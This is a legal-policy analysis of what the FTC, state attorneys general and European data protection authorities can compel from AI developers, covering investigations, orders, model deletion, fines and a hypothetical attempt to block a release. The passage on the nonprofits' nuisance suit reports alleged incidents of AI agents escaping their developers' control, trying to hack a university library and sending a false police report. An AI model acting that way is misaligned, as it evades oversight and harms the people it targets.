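Since courts rarely review the FTC's refusals, its leadership makes the final decision on most complaints. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reports that the agency typically has five commissioners, three of them from the president's party. From 1914 the law allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts that the administration accused Slaughter of none of those failings and told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities.

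Slaughter sued and won in a lower court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that also concerned a dismissed FTC commissioner. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, holding 6–3 that limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners violate the separation of powers, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026).

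Supporters of the ruling can argue that voters should be able to hold an elected president responsible for how agencies enforce the law. Justice Elena Kagan warned in September 2025, when the Court temporarily let the dismissal stand, that the president might extinguish the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence". For a complainant, the ruling means that a commissioner can lose the job for pursuing a company against the president's wishes or for refusing to pursue one the president dislikes. Anthropic has already complained of unequal scrutiny in the FTC's 2026 investigation. A company under investigation can contest the agency's demands in court, but someone whose complaint the FTC drops for political reasons will usually have no recourse.

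European law protects data protection authorities from this kind of control. The GDPR requires them to act with "complete independence". In 2014 the Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken the earlier privacy directive by ending its data protection supervisor's term early.

### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

Two days after the Slaughter ruling, the FTC released a draft that shows how a president can shape its priorities. *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the ban on deceptive practices to companies that deliberately steer their models' answers. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the agency to write such a statement. The commissioners voted 2–0 to request public comment on the draft.

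The FTC's argument starts from what AI companies tell their customers. If a company leads people to expect a model that tries to give the best answer, then secretly adjusts it to serve an ideology, customers may be getting something other than what they paid for. Users might expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against other aims such as brevity, but not to follow a "hidden agenda", according to a passage quoted in the IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*. The company could cure the deception by clearly disclosing the adjustment. The FTC also argues that its statute may override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI law, which the agency says coerces companies into altering their models' output.

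In a joint comment, twenty-one attorneys general, from twenty states and the District of Columbia, asked the FTC to drop the draft (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). They agreed that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements and that the law can hold companies to them. But they denied that a model has a neutral state from which its developer departs, because developers shape its answers at every stage, starting with the choice of training data. Many developers also block answers that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The attorneys general saw no reason to think that customers feel deceived when a company adjusts a hiring tool to comply with discrimination law. They also replied that only Congress or the courts can decide that a federal statute overrides state law, and added that Colorado had repealed and replaced its act in May, before the FTC published the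 draft.

The civil liberties groups focused on free speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) compared the proposal to a federal agency checking newspapers for hidden ideology and requiring disclaimers on those that failed. They warned that a later administration could use the same power over what models say about vaccines or climate science. They also feared "jawboning", where officials use vague threats of enforcement to pressure companies into changing lawful speech. The American Civil Liberties Union (2026) made similar points but distinguished a model's speech from its use in decisions about jobs or housing, which it said governments may regulate. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected to the FTC acting as an "arbiter of truth", so the opposition extended beyond the administration's usual critics.

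The FTC has a sound point about companies that promise objectivity and secretly instruct a model to slant its answers. Its critics mostly accept that it can act against false marketing claims. Its argument that complying with a discrimination law is likely to be deceptive is much weaker, since most customers would expect a product to be legal. Its claim about overriding state law is weaker still, because a policy statement doesn't bind anyone. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, ranked such statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, but advised clients to treat this one as a sign of the FTC's priorities.

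The draft suggests priorities that are discouraging for complaints like CAIDP's. According to the attorneys general, the FTC holds that hallucinations, a model's unintended false statements, don't by themselves violate any law it enforces, because they result from technical limits rather than a choice to mislead. That position would rule out CAIDP's argument that the agency should treat GPT-4's false answers as deceptive. The attorneys general cautioned that hallucinations may become avoidable, and that leaving them in would then be a design choice.

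The FTC's draft statement could also affect safeguards, because a model's refusal to help with a weapon is a deliberate adjustment of its answers. As the ACLU noted, the FTC accepts that consumers wouldn't expect output that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect. But much scientific information about pathogens is lawful to publish, so a developer that withholds it would be wise to say so openly. The statement was still a proposal in early December 2026.

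### When the authority won't act

A complainant the FTC ignores can take the same facts to a state attorney general, who in most states answers to voters rather than the president. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states brought another suit in October. But attorneys general are as free as the FTC to decline a case.

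The remaining option is to sue the company. The FTC Act doesn't allow private lawsuits, but some state laws do. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "unlawful" covers violations of other laws. A private plaintiff can't win damages under it but can ask for an injunction, a court order requiring the company to do or stop doing something. The plaintiff doesn't have to go to an authority first.

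On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI used this law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The four nonprofits, represented by former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Their request goes further than CAIDP's in 2023, which concerned the commercial release of one company's models.

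The plaintiffs challenge the companies for building or pursuing AI that improves itself, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks. They also challenge the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers and of systems that can escape their developers' control. They call all this conduct a public nuisance, a long-established wrong that covers threats to public health and interference with the use of property. Nuisance law fits the dangers of frontier AI better than consumer law does, because the victim doesn't have to be a customer.

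The plaintiffs' evidence is stronger for specific incidents than for catastrophic harm. Besides the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, they describe an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. A court can examine these events, and if the allegations are true, they support an order for better containment. For catastrophic harm, the plaintiffs rely on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", but such warnings don't establish that training the next model is unlawful.

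Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the California law have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say that they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That may be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. However, an organisation can't count the cost of the lawsuit itself.

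Even if the plaintiffs overcome that obstacle, the judge may be reluctant to decide how fast a whole industry should develop. California courts can refuse an injunction that would require them to do an agency's work or settle complex economic policy. The nonprofits could answer that no agency licenses frontier models, so there is no regulator to defer to. That answer is stronger for a narrow containment order, which a judge could base on particular incidents, than for a freeze on development at five companies.

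No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

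## What can a consumer protection authority compel?

If the FTC takes up a complaint, it can get internal records from an AI company fairly easily. Forcing the company to change a product takes longer, and holding back a release requires either a judge's agreement or a proceeding that can last for years.

### Documents, answers and testimony

The FTC's main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand, which can require documents, physical items, written reports, written answers and testimony (FTC, 2025). Written answers are particularly useful against an AI developer because the FTC can make a company explain why it thought a model was safe to release, even if the company never recorded its reasons. A commissioner must sign each demand under a resolution the commission has passed, but the FTC doesn't need a judge's permission or proof that the company has broken the law.

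Curi reported that the demands Anthropic and OpenAI received in October 2026 were each more than 50 pages long. Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A demand for information can't itself require a design change, which would come from a later order or settlement, or from the company's wish to avoid one.

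A company that objects to an FTC demand has up to 20 days after receiving it to petition the FTC to narrow or cancel it. The company must first discuss its objections with FTC staff. The full commission decides the petition, so the company is appealing to the body that issued the demand. The FTC normally publishes these petitions, which makes it hard to fight a demand in private. A company that still refuses to comply risks contempt penalties only if it disobeys a court order enforcing the demand.

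Courts usually enforce an agency's demands for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate even out of "official curiosity", provided it has authority over the subject, its request is definite enough and the information is relevant. But a court can block a demand made for an improper motive. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, a media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Anthropic, which has complained of unequal scrutiny, could try a similar argument, but it would need evidence that the FTC was punishing it for something it had said.

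Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect a particular violation. The FTC used this power in January 2024 to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and again in September 2025 to ask seven companies about their companion chatbots. It can publish parts of what it learns. A company that ignores an order has 30 days to comply after receiving a notice of default, and then owes a penalty for each day it doesn't. At the current rate of $698 a day, a year of noncompliance would cost about $255,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The FTC can also ask a court to enforce the order, which is a more serious threat than the fine.

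None of this requires a company to delay a release while it answers. By contrast, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, and if the FTC asks for more information, they can't complete the deal until a set period after they have supplied it. Congress has not created a similar waiting period for AI models, so a developer can launch a new model while it is still answering questions about an earlier one.

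### Orders and injunctions

The FTC can bring an administrative case to make a company change its conduct. It issues a formal complaint, its lawyers present the evidence to an administrative law judge, and either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners. If the commissioners find a violation, they order the company to stop. The company can then challenge the order in a federal appeals court. An order generally becomes binding 60 days after the company receives it, unless the FTC or a court suspends it. A company can avoid this process by agreeing to a consent order, which the FTC usually opens to public comment for 30 days before making it final.

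FTC orders often run for 20 years and can go beyond the original violation. O'Melveny noted that the FTC can add "fencing-in" requirements, which keep a company from evading the order by slightly changing what it does. But the terms have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required the company to overhaul its data security to meet a standard of reasonableness without saying what it had to do or stop doing. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason, so one that required named tests before each release would have a better chance of being upheld.

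Administrative cases are slow, and in 1973 Congress gave the FTC a faster route. Under Section 13(b) (OpenJurist, *15 U.S.C. § 53*), the FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win in the end and how an injunction would affect everyone concerned. If the judge grants a temporary order before the FTC has begun its administrative case, the agency has at most 20 days to begin it before the order lapses. The court can make an injunction permanent in "proper cases".

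### Why a first violation usually carries no fine

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *What can you buy for $51,744* that the FTC normally can't get civil penalties from a company just for violating that ban, but can if the company breaks an FTC rule or consent order. This makes some sense because Section 5 is so broad that a company can't always predict what the FTC will call unfair. A company's first case therefore usually ends with an order to stop, and fines follow if it disobeys.

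Each violation of an order can cost up to $53,088, under the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Agencies normally raise such amounts every year, but they didn't in 2026 because a government shutdown had left them without the inflation figure they needed (Federal Maritime Commission, *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2026). Each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could cost about $19.4 million. The total can grow much faster if a court counts violations by customer. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of a 2012 order.

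The FTC has two main ways to penalise a company without a previous order against it. It can penalise a knowing breach of one of its rules, but it has no rule on testing or releasing AI models. It can also penalise a company that knowingly engages in a practice the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. Settlements don't count, and most of the FTC's AI cases have ended in settlements.

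Until 2021 the FTC could often take money from a first offender by suing under Section 13(b) and asking the judge to order refunds along with an injunction. It sued Scott Tucker, who ran a deceptive payday lending business, this way, and a court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). It held unanimously that a power to seek an injunction concerns future conduct and doesn't include restitution or disgorgement (the surrender of profits).

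The FTC can still seek refunds for an ordinary Section 5 violation, but it must first win an administrative case and wait for any appeals to end. It then has to persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show against a developer that published its model's risks before launch. A developer could therefore earn money from a model for years and keep the money even if the FTC eventually proved the release was unfair.

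### Model deletion

The FTC has sometimes required a company to destroy a model, which can hurt far more than a fine. Its case against Everalbum, settled in 2021, set the pattern. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them, and it used faces from users' photos to train software it sold to other businesses. The settlement required it to delete the closed accounts' photos, the face data it had derived without consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

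The 2022 case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, was based on a children's privacy rule. WW's Kurbo app offered weight-loss help to children as young as eight, and the government alleged that it had collected their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW agreed to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. It also paid $1.5 million, a penalty the government could seek for a first offence because WW had allegedly broken a rule.

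In its December 2023 case against Rite Aid, the FTC objected mainly to how the company had used face recognition. The pharmacy chain had used it to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers around shops, searched them or called the police. The FTC called this unfair and also alleged that Rite Aid had violated an earlier data security order. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or algorithms built from them.

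These precedents don't apply well to frontier models. Everalbum had broken specific promises about an identifiable set of photos, and WW had allegedly broken a specific rule. A frontier developer takes much of its training data from the public web, and no general US privacy law forbids that. A developer is at greater risk if it trains on data it promised not to use. In January 2024, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to models that they might have to delete models built on customers' data in breach of such a promise.

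Even then, the misused data might be a tiny part of the model's training data. Courts require an FTC remedy to be reasonably related to the violation, and a developer would argue that destroying the whole model is disproportionate. The FTC could answer that the developer can't reliably remove the data any other way. No court ruled on these arguments in the three cases, because the companies settled. If the FTC seeks deletion in court under Section 13(b), developers could also cite the AMG ruling and argue that deletion is a form of disgorgement. The FTC would have to present deletion as a way to prevent future misuse.

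Destroying a widely used general model would also take a working product from millions of people and from the businesses that build on it, whereas Everalbum had closed the Ever app, and Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition, before either company settled. Deletion based on misused data also has little to do with what a model can do, so an authority could not use it against a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data but could use it against a harmless model trained on misused data. After deletion, the developer could train a replacement. Everalbum's successor, Paravision, continued to sell face recognition and said its latest model used none of the Ever users' data.

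The Rite Aid case is a more promising precedent because the FTC based it on what happened when Rite Aid used the system. But the agency had years of evidence about false accusations in stores, and it would have nothing comparable for a model that nobody outside its developer had used.

### The Rytr order and its withdrawal

The FTC can also undo its own orders. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could also draft customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people and that the review tool was unfair. It said some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC barred it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

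Ferguson became chairman the next month. In a July 2025 AI plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the agency cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025. The order had lasted about a year, though orders of this kind often last 20 years.

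In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC wrote that a supplier is liable for its customers' deception only if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The original complaint hadn't alleged that anyone published a fake review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged that the tool had honest uses. On the unfairness claim, the FTC found that the complaint hadn't adequately alleged likely injury, and it faulted its predecessors for dismissing the tool's benefits without evidence.

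The criticism about missing evidence is fair. The agency's comparison of Rytr with pencils and typewriters is less convincing, because the order covered only services built or promoted for writing reviews and left the company free to sell a general writing assistant. The FTC pointed to no new facts about Rytr, and a different majority reached the opposite conclusion from the same allegations.

Rytr consented to the cancellation, so nobody with the right to challenge it had a reason to. A consent order on model safety could be cancelled in the same way after a change of leadership, and a later commission would have to start a new case to restore it. The FTC's reasoning also weakens complaints like EPIC's, which relied on the same theory about suppliers. The agency still accepts cases about false claims for AI products, and cited as an example of proper enforcement its order against DoNotPay,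 which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

### What state attorneys general can add

State attorneys general can often get penalties for a first violation, and they can sue without first holding an administrative trial. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer law. A violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one wilful violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. OpenAI would dispute that way of counting, and courts can set penalties below the maximum.

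Florida's other requests show how much wider a state's case can be. It wants damages, including triple and punitive damages, and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It also wants permanent injunctions that would

- stop the practices it calls unfair, deceptive or a public nuisance,
- bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notice to parents and their verified consent,
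- stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them.

Florida bases some of these requests on negligence, defective design and public nuisance, none of which depends on the FTC's tests. A design defect claim is especially useful because, even if nobody was misled, it lets a court consider whether OpenAI could have built a safer product. Florida must still prove that the design caused the injuries.

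Florida's complaint of June 2026 didn't specifically ask the court to stop new models. In September, when the state sought a temporary injunction, it added a demand for outside oversight of them, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, it also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. The request about minors fits a state's powers better, since it concerns a product sold in Florida and the people Florida says that product has harmed. Development happens mostly elsewhere and affects customers everywhere, so OpenAI can argue that one state shouldn't control it.

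### Binding commitments in Europe

Consumer authorities in the European Union enforce a similar ban on misleading and unfair commercial practices. Since 2020 an EU regulation has guaranteed them a minimum set of powers, including the power to accept a company's commitments to end an infringement. Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, can make such commitments binding and close a case without finding that the company broke the law. If the company breaks these commitments, the AGCM can fine it up to €10 million. The AGCM used this procedure with the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers.

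When an infringement affects consumers in many EU member states, national authorities can act together. If the company doesn't offer adequate commitments, or breaks those it has made, they can impose fines, and the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. European authorities can therefore threaten fines in a first case, which the FTC usually cannot do.

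The EU regulation also allows interim measures where consumers collectively risk serious harm and, as a last resort, the blocking of a website. National law determines whether an authority can impose these measures itself or must ask a court. The measures could in principle keep a chatbot from consumers, but the authority would need to link the danger to a breach of consumer law. Commitments from the company are easier to get, but because the company proposes them, they are more likely to cover warnings and contract terms than the release of a model.

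### A worked case: stopping a release next week

Suppose a developer in San Francisco announces that it will release a model next Monday. FTC staff believe the model would give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, and the commissioners want to stop the release.

An administrative case would take too long, so the FTC would have to ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order under Section 13(b). Courts can act within a week. In June 2023 the FTC asked a court in northern California to stop Microsoft from buying the game publisher Activision Blizzard, and a judge froze the deal the next day. Another judge held a hearing and refused a longer injunction about four weeks after the FTC sued. But the agency had already spent months investigating that merger. Here it would have a week, which is less time than the developer would get to contest a demand for documents. Unless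 it was already investigating, the FTC would need evidence from a whistleblower, an outside tester or the company's own publications.

The FTC would next have to show that the company is "about to violate" the law, and a published launch date helps. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma, Inc.* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected an FTC lawsuit against a drug company over conduct that had ended almost five years earlier. Chief Judge Smith wrote that Section 13(b) was not meant for "hypothetical conduct" or mere suspicion. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, and the FTC could easily distinguish it because this developer has announced a launch date. But releasing a model isn't illegal in itself, so the FTC would still have to explain why this release would break the law.

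Proving deception may not be enough to stop a release. Suppose a company has promised customers that it won't release any model that fails a certain biosecurity test, and a leaked report shows that its next model failed. The FTC would have a good chance of proving a violation. However, the company could withdraw the promise, publish the test result and release the model the next day. A judge might order the company to correct its claims but would have less reason to block the model.

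The FTC would probably have to argue unfairness to block the product itself, and this is where it would most likely fail. Even with strong test results, it would have to show that injury was likely before anyone had been hurt with the model. The company would point to its safeguards and quote the Rytr decision, in which the FTC wrote that consumers benefit from new tools "even though almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses". The FTC could answer that Rytr's case concerned fake reviews, while this one concerns a weapon that could kill thousands of people. That answer is strong on the size of the injury, but it doesn't establish how likely the injury is.

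The judge would also weigh the effects of waiting. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, the numerical values that let anyone run it, a mistake would be irreversible because people could keep copies, and this would help the FTC considerably. If the company kept the model on its own servers, it could promise to watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. The FTC could reply that a few weeks' delay would do the company little harm compared with the harm from an attack. The company would respond that it might lose customers and fall behind competitors.

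The company might also argue that a ban would violate the First Amendment, especially if it planned to publish the weights. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a model or its output. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even so, a judge with only a few days to decide might prefer a narrower order requiring a specific safeguard.

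If the FTC did win, it would gain some time. A temporary restraining order usually lasts about two weeks, and the agency would then need enough evidence to get a preliminary injunction. It would also have to begin an administrative case and eventually prove the violation.

The FTC would be in a much stronger position if the developer were already under an order to pass specified tests before each release. It could then ask a court to enforce the order, and would only have to show that the company had skipped or failed a test. Under its 2019 settlement over Facebook, Meta has to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, but it doesn't have to review whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

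## What can a data protection authority compel?

A chatbot uses personal data in every conversation, so a European data protection authority can take one off a national market almost at once by ordering the company to stop using that data. But the authority has to justify the order under privacy law, and for several of the largest developers, the power to act across Europe belongs mainly to Ireland's authority.

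### Demands for information

Article 58 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lists the powers that every authority has. When investigating a company, an authority can audit how it handles data, access the personal data, and order the company to supply any information the authority needs. Subject to national procedure, the authority can also enter premises and inspect equipment. An authority that suspected a developer of training a model on medical records could ask for the training data, the rules used to filter it, and any tests of whether users can extract it.

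Refusing access infringes the GDPR and falls in the highest bracket of fines, so the authority, unlike the FTC, doesn't first need a court order.

The information has to serve the authority's work on data protection, so a demand for a model's biosecurity test results would be hard to defend. The right to inspect premises is little use if all of a developer's computers are in Texas. The authority then depends on what the company chooses to send, though it can punish the company for withholding information.

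### Warnings, orders and bans

The mildest corrective power is a warning that a company's planned processing is likely to break the law. A warning doesn't bind the company, but it is the only corrective power that Article 58 expressly applies to planned processing, so it suits a model still in development. A developer that went ahead despite a warning would struggle to argue that the infringement was accidental, and an intentional infringement can lead to a higher fine. The authority can issue a reprimand for processing that has already broken the law.

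An authority can issue a binding order requiring a company to grant a person's request, such as erasing their data, or to bring its processing into line with the GDPR "in a specified manner and within a specified period". An order to change processing could require, for example, a clearer privacy notice or a way to opt out of training. An authority can also suspend transfers of data to a country outside the EU. If it suspended transfers to the United States, a developer that answers European users from American servers would have to process their data in Europe or stop serving them.

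The strongest order an authority can issue is a temporary or permanent ban on processing personal data, which the GDPR defines broadly enough to include collecting, storing, using and disclosing it. A chatbot has to receive a user's message, usually link it to an account, and use it to generate a reply. Even a service without accounts receives each user's internet address, which the GDPR can treat as personal data. A company barred from processing the data of people in Italy therefore can't offer them the chatbot. The Garante's March 2023 order concerned data, but OpenAI complied by suspending access to ChatGPT in Italy, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante's later ban on DeepSeek has kept that company out of the Italian market. The IAPP, an association of privacy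 professionals, has suggested that such orders may hurt a company at least as much as the better-known fines.

A ban can also be much narrower. An authority could let a chatbot keep running but forbid its developer to train on users' conversations. That would protect those users, but the developer could train its next model on other data and release it on schedule.

A national ban on a chatbot doesn't stop the model from operating elsewhere, and the company can return once it has fixed the problem. If the company is about to replace the model behind the chatbot, the authority also needs a reason under privacy law to object to the new one, and a dangerous capability wouldn't be enough by itself. One such reason would be that the developer trained the new model on a new set of data without a legal basis.

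### Can an order reach the model itself?

Stopping a service is simpler than deciding what to do with the model behind it. A developer can argue that a model's weights aren't personal data, even if the training text contained a lot of it. Hamburg's data protection authority took roughly this view in July 2024, arguing that a large language model stores statistical relationships between fragments of words and doesn't contain information about identifiable people. If that is right, an authority can act against the collection of the data and against what a chatbot writes about people, but the GDPR doesn't cover the stored model.

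In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected any general rule that they are, because training can leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form that someone may still be able to turn back into information about a person. That information counts as personal data even if it is inaccurate.

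Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it meets two conditions:

- the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant,
- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

The authority has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It should therefore examine what a competent attacker could do as well as ordinary conversations. It should also ask the developer for evidence of, for example, its steps to remove personal details before training and its tests of resistance to attack. A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't pass this test.

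Most frontier models would probably fail too. Anyone can ask a general chatbot about a politician or an actor and get facts it learned in training, and researchers have also got ChatGPT to reveal private details from its training data. A developer could filter out such answers, but would have to show that attackers couldn't bypass the filter.

If the developer had no legal basis for training the model, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data and on who is using it. If it does contain personal data and the same developer runs it, the authority should decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the model, it has to count the unlawful training against itself when it balances those interests against people's rights.

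A business that uses another company's model must also make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB expects a more detailed check where the use is riskier, and a business can't plausibly claim to be unaware of an infringement that an authority or court has already found. A finding against one developer could therefore create legal risk for every European company that builds on its model, even if the authority ordered nothing further. This may put more pressure on the developer than a fine, since those customers can switch to a rival.

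If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR wouldn't apply to running the model, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later operation. This gives developers a good reason to remove personal data, but it also means a developer could break the law to build a model and keep the benefits. The authority can still punish the training, but the EDPB's opinion is unclear on whether the authority could order the developer to erase a model that no longer contains anyone's data.

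The EDPB accepts that an authority may order the erasure of a model that contains personal data, but treats this as a late resort. The authority might first impose a fine, temporarily limit processing or have the developer erase the unlawful part of the training data. If that part can't be separated, the authority may consider erasing the whole dataset, the model or both. It should weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the order. It may also consider whether retraining the model would remedy the infringement.

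These factors conflict for a frontier model. The number of people affected is enormous, but so is the cost of training a replacement, and a court would want to know why a filter or partial retraining wasn't enough. Erasure would also do little if the developer had published the weights, because each company running a copy is responsible for its own processing, and the authority might need a separate case against each.

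On paper, the European power still goes further than the FTC's practice of ordering model deletion, because an authority can act on the lack of a legal basis for training, without showing that a company broke a promise about particular data. But the opinion is guidance. Authorities should take the utmost account of it, but a court can read the GDPR differently. The nearest precedent comes from South Korea, where the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the payment company Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a model that scored customers' creditworthiness. That model was specialised and built from an identifiable set of customer records, so ordering its destruction was much easier to justify than it would be for a general model.

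### Fines, and how much companies pay

Article 83 of the European Union's regulation sets two ceilings for fines, which apply even to a first infringement. Breaches of duties such as data protection by design or the impact assessment can cost up to €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The higher ceiling is €20 million or 4%. It covers the lack of a legal basis, inaccurate data, violations of people's rights and disobedience of an authority's order. If *T* is the turnover in euros, the formula for the more serious group is:

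maximum fine = the larger of €20 million and 0.04 × *T*

Once turnover passes €500 million, the maximum fine is a percentage of turnover rather than a fixed amount. A developer with €30 billion in turnover could owe up to €1.2 billion for training without a legal basis, but only up to €600 million for failing to carry out an impact assessment. If it broke several provisions through the same or linked processing, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the most serious infringement.

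Turnover is an awkward basis for capping fines on AI developers. A young company may spend billions on training before it earns much, and because the formula uses the previous year's turnover, the cap lags behind fast-growing sales. Most fines are well below the maximum. The authority has to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, whether it was intentional, how well the company cooperated and what it gained. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) give authorities a common method, so that fines for the same conduct don't vary vastly between countries.

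Companies have paid very little of what Ireland's Data Protection Commission has fined them. The Commission's own list, *Fines*, showed €4.04 billion imposed as of April 2026 and about €20 million collected, or 0.5%. Most of the money collected came from a single €17 million payment by Meta. Every larger fine on the list was under appeal, including a €225 million fine against WhatsApp from August 2021. After a new fine against Google, the total imposed reached about €4.5 billion in September, with barely €20 million paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Google has since gone to court over that fine of €403 million for eight infringements concerning users' location data, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

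These figures are weak evidence that Ireland doesn't really enforce the law, though critics cite them as proof. noyb, for instance, has said that the Irish authority has in practice not enforced the GDPR against large American technology companies. But under Irish law, a company owes nothing until a court confirms the fine. If the company doesn't appeal, the authority has to ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine and then gives the company 28 days to pay. If it does appeal, the authority can't collect until the appeal ends. Small public bodies and local firms have generally paid, while multinationals have had the money and the motive to contest their fines.

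The delay still weakens the threat of a fine. A company that can put off a fine for five years can use the money in the meantime and may never have to pay. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the authority hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality. The Rome court that annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine the same month did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

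### One lead authority for Europe

That annulment was based on the lead authority rule, often called the "one-stop-shop". Under this rule, a company that operates across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) deals in cross-border cases only with the authority where it has its main establishment. Without the rule, it would have to answer to an authority in each of 30 countries.

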